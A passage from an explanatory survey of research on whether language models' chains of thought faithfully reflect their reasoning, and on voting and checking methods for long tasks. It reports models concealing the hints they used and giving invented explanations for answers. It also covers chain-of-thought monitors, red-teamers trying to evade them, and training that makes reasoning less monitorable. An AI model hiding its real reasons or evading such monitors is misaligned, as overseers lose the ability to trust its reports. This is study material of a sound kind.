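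The 55.4% is a poor estimate of how often the final answer misleads anyone. The model was asked to select one option, and many final answers were just a letter. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint, but a bare "B" gives no reasons at all. The keyword lists also include ordinary words such as "consistent", "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in thousands of tokens of reasoning for unrelated reasons, so the search may count mentions of a hint in the chain of thought that aren't there. It may also miss paraphrased mentions in either the chain of thought or the final answer.

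In the more serious cases, the final answer gives a false explanation. In a medical question about patients with diabetes and catheters, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought gave a reason to prefer the option about urinary infections. Its final answer gave the hinted option instead, with the explanation that these patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. That explanation appeared nowhere in the chain of thought. A reader who saw only the final answer would have had a plausible explanation and no sign of the hint. Young found this case among about 60 he examined closely, and he doesn't estimate how common such explanations are.

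### Whether an omission is a false account

A chain of thought can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 answers per question from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought mentions the hint, counting only samples that gave the hinted answer. With a hint from a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more samples made little difference.

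Zaman and Srivastava think the increase suggests that the omissions were partly due to compression. They may be right, but their measure overstates how often a user would see the hint mentioned. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains of thought, there is an 89% chance that at least one in 16 will mention it, but a user normally sees only one. They also examined the models' internals and found that a hint can affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. This finding better supports their view that an omission doesn't make the whole text irrelevant.

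They don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but not treating one as a sufficient explanation without further checks. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on how much it proves when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint.

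### METR's reply

METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses when it needs one. A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. But if decoding a hint is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the model has to write out some of the decoding. On this view, mention rates were low because the hints were too easy to need the scratchpad, so the rates reveal little about whether a model could hide a long calculation or a complicated plan.

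To test this, METR wrote 131 clues ranging from plain statements of the answer to small problems. One of the harder ones gives the answer as (123 × 456 + 789) − 49,956, which is 6,921. METR first asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B to decode the clues without a chain of thought, to find out which clues needed one. It then attached the clues to difficult mathematics questions with whole-number answers, keeping only questions that the model being tested had failed in all ten attempts without help. A correct answer was therefore almost certainly due to the clue.

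METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts one that shows all the main steps of decoding the clue, even if it misstates where they came from. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model attributes the multiplication to a dream, works out 16 and adds 7. This chain of thought is faithful only under the relaxed definition.

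Among 21,272 runs with clues that had to be worked out, METR found only three that plausibly failed to meet the relaxed definition. In one, the clue gave the answer as the length of a line of Latin plus 59. The chain of thought discussed an unrelated problem about sets and didn't count any letters, but the model still gave the correct answer, 113. METR isn't certain that these three are real failures.

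By the strict definition, the models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues. They needed to write out the calculation in the scratchpad, but they could still leave out where it came from. The evidence is also narrower than the number of runs suggests, because the runs repeat about 55 clues on average, many of them similar, across models, prompts and questions. And METR had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. These instructions may have made the models mention the clues more often.

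A monitor may not need a faithful account. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was easy enough to need no working. A chain of thought looks suspicious if it makes no progress on a hard problem and then produces the right number, even if it never mentions a clue. Expert testers spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the models hide their use of clues, but did not defeat the detector.

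The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. If 1% of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch 99 of the 100 and raise about 376 false alarms, so roughly four flags in five would be wrong. METR made the honest runs unusual on purpose, which may have increased false alarms. Even so, it considers the detector unsuitable as the only safeguard where one missed case would be very harmful. The comparison was also easier than real monitoring. The runs with clues involved problems the model couldn't solve, while the honest runs involved problems it could, and the detector may have responded to that difference.

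Other results support the distinction between easy and difficult influences. Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions on its own models at about the same time. Arav Dhoot later repeated that work on 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without mentioning them at a rate well above the baseline, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, reports that a weaker model monitors a stronger one better when it can read the stronger model's chain of thought, and that this access also makes extra computation more useful to the weaker model.

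### Influences that need no working

METR accepts that its argument doesn't cover simple influences on a model's answer. Its examples include a model considering an applicant's protected characteristics when reviewing a CV, or agreeing with a user's opinion. Neither requires any calculation, so the chain of thought may not mention it.

An influence can also act on choices that already have good arguments on both sides. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that hidden information can sway such choices while every step still looks plausible, so searching the text for logical gaps won't reveal it. For example, a model comparing two suppliers might give more weight to price when the user seems to favor the cheaper one, and to quality when the user seems to favor the other. According to the essay, this is a minor problem for monitoring, because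 small pushes may produce some harmful behavior but not a complex scheme. It is a larger problem for someone who wants to know why the model recommended a supplier. Running the comparison again without the user's apparent preference would tell them more than rereading the text closely.

Training that rewards correct answers can strengthen an influence of this kind. In one experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems that came with hinted answers. The hints were correct 75% of the time, so always copying them would score about 75% without any arithmetic. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while its chain of thought still rarely mentioned them. This is consistent with METR's argument, because copying a number needs no working. The paper's modified training methods, which push the model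 to rely on its chain of thought, made the reasoning more faithful on the same task.

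## Whether the written steps do the computing

A chain of thought may contain the calculation that produced the answer even if it never mentions a hint. It may also mention everything relevant and have no effect on the answer, because a model could reach an answer before writing anything and then produce a derivation that leads to it. The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes too.

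### Four ways to change the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. One of their questions says that 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV and that 24% of those own at least four. It asks what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and chose option D. The tests would change this text as follows:

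- **Cutting it short.** The model has to answer after, say, the first sentence. If it still chooses D, it didn't need the rest.
- **Inserting a mistake.** The model continues from a faulty step. If its answer changes, it was relying on that step.
- **Paraphrasing.** A language model rewords the text without seeing the question. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader wouldn't notice.
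- **Using filler.** Rows of dots replace the text. If accuracy stays as high as with the real text, the model was benefiting from the extra computation and not from the words.

In the mistake test, the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, which changed the model's answer. The model calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, though 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

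The tests covered eight multiple-choice tasks, including these five:

| Task | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

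The percentages of changed answers are averages over all the points where the experimenters cut or altered the text. The model clearly used what it had written on algebra, but on easy science it nearly always gave the same answer regardless of the changes. Paraphrasing the text hardly affected accuracy, and filler never improved it, so where the text helped this model, the benefit seems to have come from its meaning.

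An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the model wrote the rest of the reasoning after the inserted mistake and could have corrected the mistake there. The small reasoning model that Zhou, Rong and Lin tested nearly always recovered from a false statement in its reasoning. The mistake test would suggest that this model's answers don't depend on its written reasoning, although the model may have used that reasoning to detect the error.

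### Good models look unfaithful on a common measure

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

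This measure has a problem, because two correct answers to a multiple-choice question are always the same answer. If a model is right a share *a* of the time without the text and *b* with it, then

share of matching answers ≥ a + b − 1

On easy science, this minimum is 0.96 + 0.96 − 1, or 92%. On algebra, the same calculation gives a number below zero, so there is no minimum. A model that is very good at a task must look unfaithful on this measure, even if it works through every question properly when it has the chance.

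Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three older families of open models and found the same problem. After they corrected for the tendency of weak models to favour certain answer letters, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected measure. They doubt that the measure reflects faithfulness at all.

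In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) applied the measure to newer models on 100 school word problems. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures deserve little weight, because Claude's rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta sampled five chains of thought per problem. The experiment compares each chain's answer separately with the answer given without reasoning, so sampling more chains shouldn't change the average, and a jump that large suggests a fault in the measurement.

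### Removing one step at a time

Changing the answer by removing the whole text shows that something in it mattered, but not which parts. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual sentences in the reasoning of 16 models. Their necessity score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Their sufficiency score is the share of steps that lead to the same answer when the model sees only that step. They combine the two as

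necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

so a model scores close to 1 if it needs every step and no step is enough alone. The table shows some of the results for judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and for school word problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
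| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty do not firmly establish either of their two conclusions, that most leading models write decorative reasoning and that o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models reason genuinely.

Low necessity means that deleting a written step rarely changes the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the steps have no effect. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about the review "very, very slow", and each pointed to a negative verdict, so deleting one leaves four others. If two independent routes can each produce the answer, deleting a step from one never changes the result, and every step has zero necessity. Basu and Chakraborty therefore overestimate the number of routes needed when they reply that a necessity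 of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000, which they consider absurd.

The very high scores are suspicious too. A review has only two verdicts, so a model that sees one useless step and guesses should match its original verdict about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Either it reversed its verdict on almost every attempt or, more likely, many of its replies contained no verdict the scoring program could read.

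The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which scored 2% on the maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning the model needs to write something but no particular step matters. They tried stricter answer formats to rule out a formatting problem, and Kimi then scored 0% on the reviews as well. A model that couldn't judge reviews would still get about half right by guessing, so a score of zero suggests formatting was the problem.

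Basu and Chakraborty ran a more convincing experiment, comparing each model with itself on artificial reviews they wrote. Some reviews had a single cue and others had conflicting ones, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". With conflicting cues, step necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. A single step matters more when the other steps don't already point to the same answer.

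### Whether the last steps matter

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that steps beyond 70% to 85% of a chain of thought have little influence on the answer, or even a harmful one. Their measure uses the model's confidence, so it can detect an effect too small to change the answer. Let *m* be the gap between the network's score for the correct answer's first token and its score for the strongest wrong one. The experimenters corrupt one step, delete everything after it and calculate

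influence = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

If the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. A negative value means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the damage.

The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on 100 problems per task. The tasks were school word problems, finding the next closing bracket in a nested sequence, and logic problems about made-up categories. This table shows the step with the greatest influence, which the study treats as the start of the decline.

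| Task | Total steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine results fall between 70% and 85%. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on logic, the last step had the most influence, so there were no later steps over which influence could decline.

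A low score near the end may also mean that the earlier steps already contain enough to answer the question, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. In a word problem, the last sentence often repeats a result from the line before, so damaging the repetition does little harm. The finding is therefore a poor reason to cut the last fifth of a current reasoning model's working.

The differences between tasks are more informative. On word problems, the average influence was 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma, so all three models relied on the text. On logic, Gemma was right 99% of the time, but its average influence was −52. The logic problems may have been easier than their 16 steps suggest. In the example Ye and colleagues print, the question is whether Sam is a wumpus, but none of the rules mentions a wumpus, so a model could answer "false" without following the rules.

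### Reading the answer inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for its answer there by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the numbers inside the network as it processes a token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answer at different points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the probes' predictions with those of a monitor that was given only the written text, and with the answers the models gave when forced to stop early.

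On easy MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor could. Boppana and colleagues call the text after that point performative because it doesn't reveal that the model is already confident in its answer. They found more genuine reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard, multi-step science questions. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

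Performative text can still be useful. A model that is confident after a few sentences may use the rest to check its answer, though on most easy questions the check will change nothing. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading shifted a lot, which is evidence that reasoning models don't write "wait" purely out of habit.

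A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that it uses that information. Ye and colleagues used a probe to read bracket depth from inside Gemma with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma got none of the bracket problems right.

Basu and Chakraborty offer another kind of internal evidence, from a small reasoning model that passes each token through 28 layers in sequence. The predicted answer settled by layer 7, which they take as a sign that the model had decided before it reasoned. But the model runs through all the layers again for every token, so an early layer can settle on an answer that the model needed several paragraphs to work out. The test also covered only 15 problems.

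*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) tests a reasoning step by adjusting the network to forget the step's content. Deleting the step from the text would leave that knowledge in the network, so the model might produce the missing fact again. After the model forgot certain steps, its reasoning supported a different answer, which suggests that it had been using their content. People didn't find the most influential steps plausible, so readers may be poor judges of which steps matter.

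Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any working. One pathway in the network estimates the size of the sum, another determines that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model falsely described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation came after the answer and so could not affect it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the input. Written steps can therefore help compute an answer even in a model that describes its own mental arithmetic wrongly.

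### When a model needs to write things down

The number of layers limits how many dependent operations a network can carry out before it must produce a token. If each operation takes at least one layer, a network with *L* layers can do at most *L* of them in a row before producing a token, but it can do up to *m* × *L* over a text of *m* tokens, with the text serving as working memory.

The limit applies only when a model has to carry out the steps in order. A model can skip steps if it has memorized the answer or finds a shortcut, and it can do some steps in parallel, so a long derivation may be redundant on an easy question. A stronger model may also need less text for the same question because it has learned more answers and shortcuts.

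Several results fit this account. Lanham and colleagues gave models sums with 2 to 16 numbers, and models of any given size changed their answers less often on the easier sums. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task and METR's clue experiment, models needed written working for the longer sums and the harder clues.

LogiQA and HellaSwag are exceptions. On LogiQA, cutting the text changed the answer fairly often, but writing it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, writing it lowered accuracy by five points. The text influenced the model in both cases without helping it much, so influence alone doesn't show that a step is doing useful computation. Gemma's results on the 16-step logic problems suggest that length doesn't reliably show difficulty either.

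### What training does to faithfulness

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could make a model's written reasoning more or less faithful. It rewards a model for using its text well, since that leads to more correct answers. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether it follows from the text or contradicts it.

Basu and Chakraborty write that this kind of training reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The figure comes from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, a benchmark of 7,186 problems. Han and colleagues place a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. To count as faithful, the model must meet three conditions:

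1. Without the flawed argument, its reasoning and answer agree.
2. With the flawed argument, they still agree, and the model explains any departure from what came before.
3. The flawed argument changes the conclusion of its new reasoning or its final answer.

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of the results failed at least one condition. To study training, Han and colleagues compared versions of two models with 7 billion parameters. These are the percentages that counted as faithful:

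| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitating worked examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not reported |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The drop of 10 to 14 points is the difference between the second and fourth rows. It comes from two small models, and the rewards depended on the format of the reply as well as its correctness. Reinforcement learning without worked examples barely changed this measure in MiMo, although that comparison is less exact because fewer problems met the conditions for the test. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the measure in both models.

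The measure also penalises the useful skill of correcting errors. A model that points out the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer fails the third condition, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Reinforcement learning teaches models to recover from mistakes, so it could lower their scores by improving this skill. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because most failures came from inconsistent replies, in which the model typically dropped the flawed argument without saying so or gave an answer that its new reasoning didn't support.

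Silent corrections may also explain why the scores were lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). A model has to abandon a wrong sum to get a problem right, but it can defend a flawed legal argument to the end. Written working should matter most in mathematics, so the low score there is a reason not to treat the different tests as measures of the same thing.

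Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning for the high step necessity of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the R1 models they tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the full R1's output. They also label Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning, though they acknowledge that its developer hasn't disclosed this and that they inferred it from the model's behavior. Because of that inference, Grok-4's low score can't be used as evidence that reinforcement learning raises step necessity.

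OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less monitorable, meaning that the model is harder to oversee by reading what it writes.

Developers could reward faithfulness directly. Basu and Chakraborty propose removing a random step during training and rewarding the model when its answer changes. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 problems, this gave a higher average reward than training for correctness alone, but the two methods reward different things, so their averages aren't comparable. The method could make a model worse at solving problems, because a model that fills in the missing step would lose the reward.

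Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest training a model's descriptions of itself to match how it behaves across related inputs. If a model writes that it chose a supplier on price, raising that supplier's price enough should change its choice. A reward based on this comparison would require the model's stated reasons to affect what it does, but wouldn't require every sentence it writes to be necessary.

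## Voting, decomposition and outside checks

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps in a row without an error, according to the compounding formula. Better training can raise the per-step accuracy, but anyone who already has the model can also ask it for each step several times and keep the most common answer.

### Voting on each step

Suppose the software collects five answers from this model for every step and takes the majority. The step goes wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is

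P(step wrong) = 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

where 10 and 5 count the ways to pick which three or four answers are wrong. The error rate falls from one in 100 to about one in 100,000, and all 1,000 steps now succeed about 99% of the time. The sum also assumes that the wrong answers all agree. If they differ from one another, the right answer can win with only two votes.

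Five votes are more than most steps need. A more efficient rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by *k* votes. When a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a million, ten times lower than with five fixed votes. The average step takes 3.06 votes. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 99, so the required lead grows very slowly as the task gets longer.

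| Lead required | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 90% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

These gains depend on the votes being independent. Suppose a tenth of the model's errors are shared, so that on one step in 1,000 every vote has the same wrong answer. Then no number of votes can raise the success rate over 1,000 steps above 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If all the errors are shared, voting doesn't help and the rate stays at 0.004%.

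Extra votes can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer on a step 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, one attempt is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 15%. Voting removes errors that vary between runs, but it makes an error that most runs share more likely to be the final answer.

### A million moves of the Tower of Hanoi

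*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In Apple's experiment, the reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed at around eight disks, or 255 moves.

The MAKER system makes separate model calls for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Under the strategy, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise makes the only legal move of another disk. The model sees none of the earlier history, so a long context or a record of past mistakes can't mislead it.

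The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, and it had no tools. Meyerson and colleagues measured its accuracy on a sample of steps, then set the required lead at three votes. By the formula above, a lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect run if the model errs on fewer than about 0.37% of steps, and this model's error rate was on the order of 0.1%. The full run finished without a wrong move.

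The system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. About 10% of replies beyond 700 tokens were wrong, but they were too rare to change the average much. Discarding replies did more to reduce shared errors. If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 replies, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one step in the whole run. The actual number of such steps was much higher when the system tried to repair badly formatted replies, and lower when it discarded them.

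Even so, one step took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model often read one list from the wrong end, taking disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2. Two of the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print share this misreading but write the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

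The run made at least three calls per move, or over 3.1 million in total. If every reply had been 256 tokens long, the length of one of the shortest, the output would have totaled about 800 million tokens. Lawsen found that a model needed fewer than 5,000 tokens to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code would be easier and say they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps.

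The method depends on small steps because votes on long answers rarely match. At 99% accuracy per move, a run with 100 moves per call would cost about 2.7 times as much as a run with one move per call, and a run with 500 moves per call would cost about 150 times as much.

### Who divides the task

People supplied the strategy, decided what counted as one step and chose what information to pass from one model call to the next. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, announced it in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), which describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and leaves planning to future work. Meyerson and colleagues point out that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. That is a fair reply for a famous puzzle, but it is little evidence about tasks that nobody has divided into steps before.

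In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini also broke the problems down itself. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. However, multiplication is usually taught as a series of smaller steps.

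*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes how a mathematician and an AI agent put a proof from mathematical physics into machine-checkable form. The agent could prove a well-specified lemma and split one that was too large, but it couldn't reliably judge where to split it, which of several equivalent routes the existing library of proofs would support, or when to abandon a route. The paper presents this as a limit of one system at one time and predicts that this kind of judgment will improve fastest.

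When a task is divided, each call lacks any information the previous one fails to pass on. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares that loss with the accuracy a single agent loses as its context grows. If a longer context doesn't reduce accuracy, a single agent always does at least as well as a divided system without voting. If a longer context does reduce accuracy, the best piece size depends on the values in each case. In one of the paper's calculations, handing over after every step never beats using a single agent, but handing over after every second step does on all tasks of 28 steps or more.

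### Steps that stay hard

The Tower of Hanoi suits voting because all its steps are about equally easy. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding and jumping. With *n* checkers on each side, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the optimal strategy, allowed no tools, and required an answer to lead by three votes to win.

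OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 checkers a side but only 16% of those with 12, which take 168 moves. The same voting method got through a million moves of a different puzzle. Most steps in the checkers puzzles were nearly error-free, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so more votes couldn't help.

The usual mistake was to lose or add a checker while copying a long row of identical ones. The model often chose the right move and then wrote down the wrong board. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent this, though they didn't test it. They also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so votes from several models might share fewer errors than repeated votes from one.

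Their own remedy, LEAD, uses the fact that a step can be easier when the model arrives at it from an earlier position. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD first takes several votes on the next move. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD chooses the disputed move by a vote among these sequences.

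This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 checkers from 16% to 56%. With 13 checkers, where voting on isolated steps had broken down, it solved 76% of the puzzles, but used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. LEAD also misses errors that every vote agrees on, because a unanimous vote never triggers the longer check. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, Pushkin and Abbé had to use 70 votes per step to make such errors rarer, and token use rose to over 43 million.

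### Looking ahead before choosing

In both puzzles, the model had a correct strategy to follow. When it has to choose its own route, a step can be free of mistakes and still be a bad choice. Suppose option A is worth 5 points now and nothing afterwards, while option B is worth 1 point now and allows a 10-point move next. An agent that takes the best immediate score chooses A and ends with 5 points, while one that looks one move ahead chooses B and ends with 11.

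Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad in this way. Keeping several promising routes open doesn't solve the problem if the same scores decide which routes to keep. These are worst-case results. A similar construction makes lookahead of any fixed depth fail by placing the reward one move beyond it.

Their experiments show how often this happens in practice. A model answers a question by following links through a database of facts, and the part of the database it searches always contains a route to the answer. Some first links are traps, which look relevant but lead away from the answer. The study compares four ways of choosing:

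| Method | Fell for a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next link | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Several best-looking routes (beam search) | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE, Wang and colleagues' method, simulates many routes of up to three steps. A language model compares the routes, and FLARE uses the results to update the estimated value of each first step. The agent then takes one step and plans again from its new position. On the hardest of three question sets, average accuracy was 71.8% with FLARE, up from 59.8% when choosing step by step. Most of the gain seems to come from avoiding early errors, since even FLARE failed to recover from about 70% of them.

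Wang and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean a rule that picks the next action by its immediate score, and they conclude that reasoning isn't planning. But a reasoning model can consider later consequences in its chain of thought before it acts. The main tests used LLaMA and GPT-4o models, which aren't trained to do this. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a standard prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time. Adding FLARE to the same agent raised its success rate to 77.8%, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%. Training may therefore provide much of the benefit without a separate search procedure.

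Lookahead also requires predicting what an action will do. That is easy in a database, where a link always leads to the same place. But an agent handling a refund can't find out how a customer will respond to an offer without making it, and a model's guess about the response may be wrong in the same way as its plan.

### Checks from outside the model

A check that recognises a right answer works far better than a vote, because the right answer doesn't have to be the most common. On the step that the model gets right 40% of the time, a majority of five succeeds 32% of the time. With a perfect check, one right answer among the five is enough, so the success rate rises to 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%.

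Real checks make mistakes. Let *t* be the chance that a check accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps trying until the check accepts something, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.4 and t = 1, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 87% when the check accepts 10% of wrong answers and 57% when it accepts half of them. If it accepts every answer, the share is 40%, the same as without the check.

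When a model judges its own work, the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer can also make the answer look right on review, so *f* is highest on the errors that the review needs to catch. Samanta and colleagues contrast self-review with methods such as Reflexion, which gives a coding agent the results of tests.

A second model can judge an answer more independently than the model that wrote it, but not completely independently. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) notes that when models debate, their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. The paper distinguishes debate from sound local checks, which never certify a false claim, and classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy rather than a sound check.

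Proof checkers come closest to that standard. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so *f* is practically zero. But they don't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Test suites are weaker, as the faulty tests in the programming benchmarks showed. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, misreading a date format can make both wrong in the same way. A tool's output is often the narrowest check. An error message shows that something failed, but a database reports success even when an agent updates the wrong customer's record.

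How often the check runs also matters. Suppose a model has 99% accuracy per step on a task of 1,000 steps. If its work is checked only at the end, it needs about 23,000 full attempts on average to produce one that passes. If a perfect check follows every step and the model can retry failed steps, it needs about 1,010 single steps on average. Software and formal proofs suit long work by agents largely because an agent can compile a file or check a lemma long before the project is finished.

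### Training a model to agree with itself

Voting and checking add to the cost of every answer. Pres and colleagues propose reducing inconsistency during training instead. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't directly penalise a model for giving incompatible answers to two related questions. They add a term that scores the answers together:

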